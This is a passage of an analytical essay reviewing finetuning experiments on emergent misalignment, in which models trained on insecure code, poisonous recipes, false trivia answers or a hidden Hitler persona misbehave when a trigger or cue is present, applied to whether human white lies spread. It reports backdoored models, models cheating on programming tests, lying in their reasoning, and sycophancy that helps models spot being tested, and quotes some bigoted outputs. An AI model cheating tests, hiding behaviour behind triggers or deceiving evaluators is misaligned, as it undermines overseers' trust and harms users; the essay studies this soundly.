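Betley's team, which had found that models trained to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, trained another version with a backdoor. This model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The bad behaviour still spread to unrelated questions, but essentially only when the trigger was present.

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned a model on examples that were individually harmless. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe the experiment and reuse its data in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The training set contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as that his favourite composer was Wagner. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a prompt asked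 for that format, the finetuned model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. Otherwise, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally.

Good examples help to explain why such compartments form. Training works by lowering the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the examples are bad and that the cue appears in all of those and in none of the others. A model that ignores the cue does best by giving the bad kind of answer a probability of 0.2 everywhere, and its average loss is

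−(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50

A model that uses the cue and gives the right kind of answer a probability of 0.95 in both cases has a loss of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Training therefore strongly favours tying the behaviour to the cue.

Without the good examples, every remaining example contains the cue. A model that behaves badly with a probability of 0.95 everywhere then has a loss of 0.05, and so does a model that does so only when the cue is present. Nothing in the examples favours one over the other, so we might expect the bad behaviour to spread to cases without the cue.

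### A cue with no good examples for contrast

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) finetuned three open models only on bad advice. Every training question ended with a request to put the answer between two tags, which served as the cue. The resulting misalignment often didn't appear without the cue. Each cell below gives the rate of misaligned answers without the cue, then the rate with it.

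| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.25% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.75% / 21.25% | 1.25% / 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.25% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.25% |

The medical compartments are almost perfect, even though the finetuning included no good advice. When Saxena added good medical examples without the tags, the rates hardly changed. They were 0.2 to 0.5% without the cue and 11.8 to 21.8% with it. Saxena concludes that mixing good and bad examples plays no role in creating the boundary.

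That conclusion is too general. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained without good examples, but the behaviour was much less confined to its cue. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, with an arbitrary cue in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives at the start of a conversation. They then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. Soligo's team had used a similar penalty to keep bad advice confined to medicine.

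| Cue in the system prompt | No penalty: without cue / with cue | Penalty: without cue / with cue |
|---|---|---|
| A random code | 49.3% / 60.7% | 4.6% / 61.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 40.3% / 60.8% | 2.1% / 59.5% |
| An unusual character to play | 27.7% / 67.0% | 2.4% / 61.1% |
| A session number | 48.8% / 57.1% | 3.3% / 68.8% |

A session number made almost no compartment until the researchers added the penalty.

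These results agree fairly well with Saxena's where the two studies overlap, despite appearing to contradict them. Saxena's Llama model, trained on financial advice, misbehaved about 65% as often without the cue as with it. For Zhao's four cues, the figure ranges from 41% to 85%. Saxena's clearest results are for medical advice, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on programming tests under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It learned to write code that passed the tests it could see and failed the hidden ones. The model cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others, so the cheating was not tied to the cue. When the training also included the original model's answers to prompts without the cue, it cheated 85.1% of the time with the cue and 9.2% without it. A cue alone can sometimes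 contain a behaviour, but adding examples of good behaviour without the cue contains it much more reliably.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread beyond its cue in ChatGPT, which millions of people use. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt. OpenAI trained this personality partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

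The scoring applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of creatures such as goblins rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A habit can be growing in every setting and still be heavily concentrated in one. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others.

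OpenAI found that the habit could also spread through finetuning data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later finetuning, and the data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than the previous model did. By then, the habit also appeared in ordinary training examples that didn't contain the cue.

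### Some bad examples among good ones

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on mixed data are the closest parallel to a person who is mostly honest and occasionally lapses, because nobody planted a cue. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Of these, 10%, 20% or 30% were fish and seafood dishes that included something poisonous, such as oleander leaves. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish or seafood.

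They then asked each general question in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. On a standard test of truthfulness that didn't mention the sea, it did as well as the original model.

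These rates are low, and the researchers chose the three questions as illustrations. They took 100 answers to each question, so the lowest figure probably comes from only one or two bad answers. Containment was also less complete in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation produced a larger effect. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a piece of text in Python code. The questions were still about wishes, husbands and dinner parties.

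| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. With the cue, some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the examples were insecure. Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4o.

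Mixing good examples in with bad ones doesn't always contain the bad behaviour, as Soligo's team found with bad medical advice. One likely reason is that bad medical advice looks much like good advice on other subjects, so a model can't tell them apart as easily as it can tell bad code from good conversation.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to occasional lies. First, Ruth's three lies make up about 0.016% of her statements in a year, and a 5% share of bad training examples is roughly 300 times as large. Second, the bad examples in these experiments followed a strict pattern. Every poisonous recipe contained fish or seafood, and no safe one did. Ruth's lies also follow a pattern, since they are all about presents, but when somebody tells a few lies on no particular subject, there is no obvious cue for a compartment to form around.

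### Good training afterwards

Good examples can also come after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues used brief retraining of this kind to undo the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used far more examples, retraining GPT-4o on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the ordinary questions. The retraining also removed most of them when the coding cue was present, but the model still gave them 0.41% of the time, mainly in response to two of the eight questions.

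Hubinger and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024, that behaviour tied to a cue can outlast later safety training.

Something similar happened in more realistic training at Anthropic. Dubiński and his colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which models had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Later safety training with chat-like prompts removed the resulting misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the models carried out tasks on their own. Nobody had planned this difference, which matched the range of prompts used in the safety training.

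Apparent cures for misalignment can also depend on details unrelated to good or bad conduct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a handful of good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

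### When an innocent request becomes the cue

In the control, users always explained that they wanted the insecure code for teaching, but the test questions included no such explanation. This difference weakens the control's apparent evidence that an innocent setting stops bad behaviour from spreading.

Dubiński and colleagues added the explanation by putting each general question inside a message from someone who was preparing class materials and said the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average with the message, and almost never without it. A copy trained on secure code almost never gave them in either case. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the message, so the effect depends on the model.

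Kindness might work the same way in white lies as the teaching purpose. A model trained to tell kind falsehoods about presents could pass every ordinary test, and we might conclude that the kind setting had prevented any harm. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that an innocent setting can instead hide the harm until a similar setting comes up.

Some developers use this kind of reframing deliberately, in a technique called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. A model already following the instruction should need to change less to fit the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues report that the technique works only if the instruction's meaning matches the behaviour. They also suggest that the model may learn to show the behaviour only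 when a contextual cue is present.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. A model can be expected to behave badly when told to be evil, so tests with prompts that ask for nothing bad are more informative.

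### What sets the boundary

Saxena tested whether a cue has to appear in its exact words. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original request for tags, and 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two reworded requests. In another test, the cue was a request to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". This cue produced 17.5% misaligned answers, and requests for other phrases about ducks, such as one about quacking, produced 15.0% to 23.8%.

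Saxena concludes from this that models respond to the meaning of a cue. But the reworded requests all mentioned the same tags, and the duck phrases all contained the word "duck". Saxena doesn't report what happened when the model had to begin with "it looks like a horse". The results show that a cue needn't be exact, but not whether models respond to its meaning or just to its most important words.

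Dubiński and colleagues came closer to separating them when they trained models on the Hitler examples with an inoculation prompt. It asked for the kind of answer that "a well-known 20th-century person" might have given. With that exact prompt, the models gave their name as Hitler 90% of the time. When the researchers removed only "well-known" or "20th-century", the models never did so. Yet they did give their name as Hitler with some versions that had the same meaning but quite different wording.

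When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the persona also returned with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Some prompts brought it back even though they shared only a few words with the original. The results varied a great deal between training runs. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and brought the persona back 90% of the time in others. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping group, also reports that prompts could act as cues if they negated the training prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords.

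So neither the wording of a cue nor its meaning to us reliably predicts where the trained behaviour will appear. Kwon and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to answer, and measured how closely the activity for each new prompt matched the activity for the training prompt. The closer the match, the more strongly the prompt tended to bring back the misalignment, with correlations of 0.89 in a smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between the prompts' texts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

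The difference between the two measures was greater for a harmless habit, writing answers in capital letters. Internal similarity again predicted the habit well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while the correlations for text similarity were slightly negative, presumably because a prompt that forbids capital letters closely resembles one that demands them. The researchers tested only one family of models, and they chose the layer where their measure predicted best, which may slightly overstate its accuracy. Still, the result helps explain the odd cues. Whether a behaviour carries over from one prompt to another depends on whether the model represents the two alike, much as two situations can be the same for a person who sees them the same way.

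Zhao and colleagues found that a trained habit is also more likely to stay tied to a system prompt that takes the model far from its ordinary manner. They trained 120 models, with four habits and a range of system prompts, and measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its activity without one. This distance correlated with how well the prompt contained the habit, at an average of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear everywhere, while the same habit learned while playing an eccentric character was more likely to stay with the character.

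If this is right, a language model trained to praise presents falsely may not limit the habit to presents, although that boundary seems clear for a person. Thanking someone warmly for a present is close to how an assistant normally talks, so the false praise could easily spread to the rest of its conversation.

Earlier training can also weaken a boundary. Zhao's team trained models to mention goblins under particular system prompts and tested how often they did so under others. Models given only this training mentioned goblins 0.4% of the time under the other prompts. Models that had first learned to mention goblins without any system prompt did so 46.4% of the time under those other prompts before the prompt-specific training, and 68.0% after it.

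This can happen even when the two habits are different. In one test, the researchers trained models to praise users for correct sums, then measured how often the models confirmed wrong ones. The rate was 20.7 percentage points higher with the cue than without it. For models that had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the difference was 7.4 points.

The subject of the bad examples may matter too. Saxena suggests that risky financial advice leaks more than bad advice about medicine or extreme sports because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge, while the other two subjects are easier to separate. That is plausible, but Saxena offered the explanation after the fact, for a difference between only three subjects. One of the eight test questions is also about how to make a quick buck. If a model gave risky advice every time it got this question,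 that alone would produce a rate of 12.5%. Some of the leakage Saxena found in finance may therefore be the model giving its trained response to an ordinary question about money. This can't explain most of the leakage Zhao found, which was as high as 49.3%.

### What the compartment contains

Even a good boundary doesn't limit how badly a model behaves once the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues stress that their models then show the same broad misalignment as models without a compartment. For example, when someone preparing a class asked about gender roles, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code for teaching answered that women belong in the kitchen, although none of its finetuning was about women.

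The behaviour tied to the cue can also be worse than the training examples. In the persona experiment, the model was trained on 90 answers about composers and similar subjects. Each was harmless on its own, but together they pointed to one man, and the model then gave misaligned answers on subjects the examples never mentioned. This is as close as these experiments come to showing small harmless acts adding up to a bad character, though the acts weren't white lies and the character appeared only with the cue.

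Dubiński and his colleagues suggest that finetuning both shifts a model's general behaviour and ties some behaviour to features of the examples, such as the look of computer code. Good examples mostly reverse the general shift but can leave the behaviour tied to those features in place. The two effects would explain why the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary prompts and 65% of the time to prompts that resembled coding tasks.

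People who raise the compartmentalization objection usually assume that a habit tied to one situation is also limited to one subject, so that someone who lies about presents lies about nothing else. These experiments suggest that the lies could instead spread to other subjects whenever a present is involved. A developer who had finetuned a model to praise ugly sweaters would therefore need to test it on other subjects both with and without a present in the prompt. She could ask about a drug's side effects in a plain question, then ask again in a message from someone whose grandmother has just given him the drug and a hand-knitted scarf.

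## Models trained to give false answers

Some researchers have trained models on plain falsehoods, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. These experiments are closer to the corruption claim than those using insecure code or poisonous recipes, which can harm someone who trusts them but aren't lies. Still, a model that says something false may not be lying, and if it is, the lie may not be harmless.

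### Does the model know that its answer is false?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a looser definition of lying than Bok's, one that doesn't require an intention to deceive. Even under this definition, the paper notes, a model finetuned to say the sky is green may not be lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the answer as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. The paper examines seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and for most families it finds little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

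*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary finetuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes. Training a model to lie more often may therefore teach it only a simple habit of giving wrong answers. The paper allows that finetuning might sometimes teach a deceptive strategy instead, but says that showing this would take careful analysis.

A model trained to give false answers can still represent the correct ones internally. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, finetuned models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, using only prompts without Bob. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that the probe could recover the correct answer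 even when Bob was in the prompt and the model answered wrongly. But a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find, so these models may still have been answering by reflex.

Cooney and his colleagues wanted stronger evidence of belief, so they trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One learned to treat every user as a woman. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". When asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information. This is a lie on their definition, and probably on Bok's too. But they built these models to test lie detectors, not to find out whether a model that lies about one thing starts lying about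 others.

### Falsehoods about music, and only about music

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, tested whether a model trained to give false answers about one subject also gives them about others. They finetuned four models on 1,500 trivia questions about geography, history, science, music and films. In each version of the training data, the 300 answers about one subject were false and the other 1,200 were true. They then asked new questions on all five subjects, and counted a false answer only if the original model had answered that question correctly.

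| Model | False answers on the chosen subject | False answers on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The last column probably overstates the leakage. Because the researchers left out every question the original model got wrong, any ordinary mistake by the finetuned model counts as a new falsehood. On this evidence, a model can learn to give false answers about music and remain accurate about history.

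The true answers on the other subjects may well explain this, since they allowed the model to learn to associate the falsehoods with one subject. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and her colleagues left out the true answers. They finetuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on just 100 false answers to assorted trivia questions, then gave the models 150 prompts designed to draw out offensive replies. A classifier scored each exchange from 0 to 1 for how toxic a reader would probably find it. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini.

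The researchers suggest that the models went from getting facts wrong to getting norms wrong. But some of the toxic replies have a simpler explanation, which is that the models had learned to give short false answers to questions. When asked why people think Muslims are a threat to national security, GPT-4o replied that all terrorists are Muslims, which is vile but also a short false answer. This explanation works less well for Gemini, which wrote "Men are superior to women" when asked for a comment on the importance of feminism.

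The experiment also has two weaknesses. The researchers generated ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most toxic, so the scores reflect the models' worst replies. They also compared the finetuned models with the originals, not with models finetuned on 100 true trivia answers, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the falsehoods and how much from training on a few short answers of any kind.

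In a follow-up study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff asked misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 about themselves. The models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings fell again after training that reversed the misalignment. We would expect this if training on bad answers changes a model's picture of itself, as Anthropic suspects. It doesn't show that the changed picture causes the bad behaviour, since the ratings might reflect a change that came about in some other way.

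### Obvious lies

Dubiński and colleagues' Obvious Lies experiment is the clearest test of whether a model can learn to give false answers to one kind of question and still behave well elsewhere. Every training example began with an instruction to answer trivia questions with obviously incorrect answers and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully, so the instruction itself defined the compartment. Before finetuning, models given this instruction gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions about wishes, husbands and so on.

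To make the training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and another model, Qwen3-32B, answer trivia questions under the instruction. They threw out refusals, correct answers, and any answer that hinted it was wrong. That left 6,000 questions with a confident false answer from each model. For example, GPT-4.1 gave Mars as the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen gave it as the 47th.

The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own false answers and another on Qwen's. Models trained this way behaved well on the general questions when the prompt contained no instruction. When the prompt repeated the training instruction, the first copy gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. The first copy gave no misaligned answers when the researchers changed the instruction to ask for "obvious answers" or "right answers" to trivia questions.

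So the compartment had a different boundary from the one in the instruction. The model was supposed to be truthful and helpful about everything except trivia, but the instruction became a cue for bad answers on unrelated subjects.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and with a longer instruction that presented the wrong answers as a kind of game. These are the rates of misaligned answers to the general questions when the prompt included the training instruction:

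| Model | Instruction | Trained on its own false answers | Trained on another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Short | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Short | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Longer | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Longer | 2.1% | 18.4% |

A model is already likely to give its own answers under the instruction, so training on them should change it less. This seems to have protected DeepSeek almost completely and GPT-4.1 partly. It didn't help Qwen in these runs, though it did in another run where a stricter filter made the two sets of answers less alike.

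The instruction also helped by explaining the falsehoods. The researchers finetuned some copies of DeepSeek on false answers without any instruction, then tested them with the longer instruction. These copies gave bad replies 17.9% to 24.9% of the time, depending on which models had written the false answers. Copies trained with the instruction throughout gave bad replies 0.2% to 8.7% of the time.

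Adding the reasoning behind each false answer to the training examples, along the lines of "the user wants an incorrect answer", may also have helped. DeepSeek's rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. Most of the drop from the earlier experiment's 18.4% therefore occurred even without the reasoning. Longer answers may explain some of that drop, since answers had at most eight words in the earlier experiment and at least twenty in this one. Qwen's rate was 17.0%, and including the reasoning made no difference.

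It isn't clear that these falsehoods were lies. GPT-4.1 surely knew where Mars is when it wrote its answer, but nobody checked what the finetuned copies believed. An answer meant to be obviously wrong is also closer to a joke than to an attempt to deceive. The model wasn't told to spare anyone's feelings, so its answers resemble white lies only in doing little harm.

A judge model scored how well each answer fitted human values, so the test did not measure dishonesty directly either. Reckless advice would score badly whether it came from malice or from a habit of answering wrongly. Dubiński and his colleagues describe the replies they counted in one of the DeepSeek experiments as "obviously wrong". If the models were extending their habit of answering trivia wrongly to questions about money and marriage, that would be less sinister than developing a new evil character, but it would still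 be transfer.

Training a model on subtler falsehoods might not be safer. When Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on bad advice, subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

### From wrong answers to lies

In the experiments so far, researchers trained models on false answers and then looked for bad behaviour in general. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked specifically for lying. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, mistaken maths or mistaken medical advice. Then they used a test called MASK, putting a question to the model neutrally to find out what it believes, and again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. In one case, the model has information that an investigation found harmful substances in a product, and must answer a customer's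 question about them.

This method separates lies from mistakes fairly well. A model that has learned a false fact should give the same false answer both times, and the test doesn't count that as dishonest. On one part of the test, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on mistaken maths. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. But on another part of the test, the model trained on mistaken maths did not become less honest. Finetuning might also make a model erratic, so that it contradicts itself without any motive, and the test would count some of those contradictions as lies.

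A second test, DeceptionBench, compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. The original model's answers were deceptive 26.9% of the time. After finetuning, the rates were:

| Subject of the training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Training on severely wrong medical advice raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points over the original model and by 12.3 points over the model trained on correct advice. The second comparison is more relevant here because it compares training on false answers with training on true ones. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 180 test cases, so any one figure could easily be off by three or four points by chance. Two of the six models trained on wrong answers did no worse than the original.

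The table also shows no simple relation between the size of a falsehood and the damage it does. Subtle errors did more damage than severe ones in code, but less in maths and medicine.

Hu and his colleagues also mixed a little bad medical advice into ordinary training data. With 1% bad advice, a Qwen model's honesty score was a quarter lower than the original's, and a Llama model's was 8% lower. On DeceptionBench, however, the Llama model trained with 5% bad advice was deceptive less often than the original. The Qwen result suggests that even a small share of falsehoods can affect a model's general honesty. But Ruth lies far less often than that, and bad medical advice, which can kill people, is more serious than a small lie.

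### What about kind lies?

No published study appears to have trained a model on white lies or other well-meant falsehoods and then measured whether it deceived people about serious matters. The closest research is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth.

In one of Hu's experiments, Llama played a therapist, while another model played the clients and scored how satisfied they were with Llama's replies. The researchers then finetuned Llama on the 10,000 replies the clients liked best. The finetuned model was deceptive on 27.9% of DeceptionBench when none of the clients held what the researchers called biased thoughts, 30.5% when a tenth did, and 36.5% when all did.

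Part of that rise was in sycophancy, one of the behaviors the benchmark measures. Strategic deception rose from 28.9% to 37.8%, but that is probably only four more cases out of 45. The replies weren't clearly harmless, either. In one scenario, a client with a history of alcoholism badly wants to start binge drinking again, and a reply that pleased him could seriously harm him.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, finetuned models directly to be more sycophantic. The models became more sensitive to signs that someone was testing them, such as a prompt written in the style of an AI researcher. Noticing a test isn't deception, though it could help a model deceive its testers.

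Baek and his colleagues also argue that some apparent scheming by models is really sycophancy, because a model may misbehave in a test to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. The team could not distinguish the two by examining a model's internal activity. This would complicate any study of flattery, since a model trained to please people might seem deceptive in a test only because it was still trying to please.

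There is some reason to hope that flattery could stay separate from other dishonesty. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), recent studies have found that models represent sycophancy and truthfulness along independent directions, meaning different patterns of internal activity. Flattering users and agreeing with them also have separate directions. In principle, then, a developer could increase flattery without reducing truthfulness. But finetuning on flattering lies might still change both at once.

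One of the models Cooney's team trained gives uncritical praise to anyone who appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to training a model to tell polite white lies. But the team also trained it to deny doing this, so if it turned out to be dishonest about other things, we couldn't attribute that to the praise alone.

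A proper test would need falsehoods that the model recognizes as false. Researchers could ask a model to rate amateur poems for a stranger and keep the ones it rates badly. They could finetune one copy to tell a proud poet that the poem is wonderful, and another to give a true compliment that is just as warm and long, such as that the line about the harbour is vivid. The copies would differ only in whether their praise was a lie. The researchers could then ask both copies about a drug's side effects or a failing gearbox, varying whether they have a reason to lie and whether a proud poet is in the conversation.

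## What findings about models can show about people who lie

Suppose a developer finetunes a model to praise ugly sweaters and finds that it still tells the truth about drugs. If she tested it well, the result is direct evidence about her model, and she can use it to decide whether to release the model. It is much weaker evidence about the man who praised his grandmother's sweater, because he learns in a different way and from different things.

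Experiments on models show that a learning system can pick up a bad habit in one kind of situation and confine it to that situation. This refutes the view that falsehood must spread in whatever learns it, which is close to what Jefferson's letter says. But models have also picked up narrow habits that spread widely, so a moralist can cite the models trained to write insecure code as easily as an opponent can cite the models that misbehave only when a trigger is present.

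The containment results in models should change our minds about people only a little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone starts out thinking that white lies are as likely to stay contained in people as to spread. Because people and models have only a little in common as learners, she thinks the results in models were 60% likely if habits stay contained in people and 50% likely if they spread. She should then raise her estimate for containment in people from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%. Anyone who wants to move much further has to argue that people and models are more alike as learners than she assumes.

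### How finetuning differs from telling a lie

When a researcher finetunes a model on false answers, she usually supplies the answers rather than taking them from the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model until it is more likely to write similar text. This is closer to being drilled in someone else's lies than to telling a lie. The man with the sweater chose his words, for a reason he can remember. He may use that reason again as an excuse, treat the lie as a precedent, or feel bad afterward and decide not to do it again. These reactions could make his habit either more or less likely to spread, and finetuning has no obvious counterpart to them.

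Reinforcement learning is a closer match, since the model then learns from its own answers. Reasons can also affect what a model learns, as they did when users asked for insecure code for a class. But a model may do something that looks like lying without any sign of having chosen to. In the games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models broke public promises out of self-interest, but most models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. Reasoning may also affect models and people differently. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that, while a model reasoned, deceptive answers were more likely to become honest than honest answers were to become deceptive. A person with time to think may come up with an excuse instead.

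The amount of practice is also very different. Betley's team used 6,000 examples of insecure code. At three white lies a year, Ruth would need 2,000 years to tell that many lies, and someone who told one every day would need more than 16. This difference makes the comparison less reliable, and we don't know in which direction to correct it. A few lies might do far less to a person than finetuning does to a model. But people can learn a lot from one experience, and a child whose first lie works very well may learn more from it than a model learns from any single example.

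A liar also sets the boundary of his own habit, whereas the researchers who wrote the poisonous fish recipes set the model's by deciding which recipes would be bad. The model had nothing to gain by moving that boundary. A liar who draws his at "nobody gets hurt" may have a financial interest in where it falls, so his habit is probably harder to contain than the model's. But he can know that he has the habit and watch for it, like the judge who won't hear her brother's case.

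Finally, most of the experiments on models have other models grade replies to general questions, which isn't the same as measuring lies. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, used three GPT-4o judges to check whether a reply was misaligned, made sense and contained code. A reply that women belong in the kitchen counts against the model even if it isn't a lie, while a false reassurance about a drug's side effects wouldn't be caught because none of the questions is about drugs. So a model can score zero for misalignment on this kind of test and still be dishonest in ways that matter. Hu and colleagues did test for lies, but most studies of containment haven't.

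The experiments on people have the opposite weakness. They usually measure real cheating or lying but rarely test whether one kind of dishonesty spreads to another.

### What people and models have in common

People and models both respond to features of a situation that have no moral importance. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on models that resembles the one with the dime in the phone booth. They put a short, unrelated story before each moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell.

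The models were less likely to choose the moral action after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. In a small Llama model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral action by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with no story, even when the right choice was obvious. But every kind of story, including the pleasant ones, made this model less likely to choose the moral action, so much of the drop may have come from a small model handling extra text poorly. When the right choice was obvious, the drop from a neutral story to an unpleasant one was at most a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model in the study, often showed no significant effect. The experiment tested moral choices in imaginary scenarios and did not test lying.

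In both people and models, whether a habit appears tends to depend on what the situation means, as it did for the man who was defensive at the office and the bowling alley, and for the poisonous-recipe model when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The parallel is only rough, though, because few people lie more when someone asks them to be truthful. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The resulting models later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

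Averages can mislead us about both people and models. Tom and Leo lie equally often overall, but only Leo lies for money. With the coding cue, Dubiński's GPT-4o models gave more misaligned answers on average as the share of insecure code in their training rose. But when asked what they would wish for, models trained on a larger share sometimes gave fewer misaligned answers. The researchers trained six copies at each of three shares and concluded that this reversal wasn't noise.

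These similarities are useful mainly for designing research on people. They suggest we should test the man with the sweater on his taxes and also on situations that resemble receiving a present in the way that matters to him, such as hearing about a friend's hopeless business plan. We should also report the result for each situation separately.

### Do models have global traits?

If dishonesty were a global trait in models, a model that was more dishonest than others at one kind of task should usually be more dishonest at other kinds too. Some of the best data on this come from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine recent models 1,532 tasks in three families. In one, the model used tools and reported the results, so it could claim to have downloaded a file that didn't exist. In another, it wrote code and could cheat on the tests. In the third, it worked through a long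 job and could hide earlier failures.

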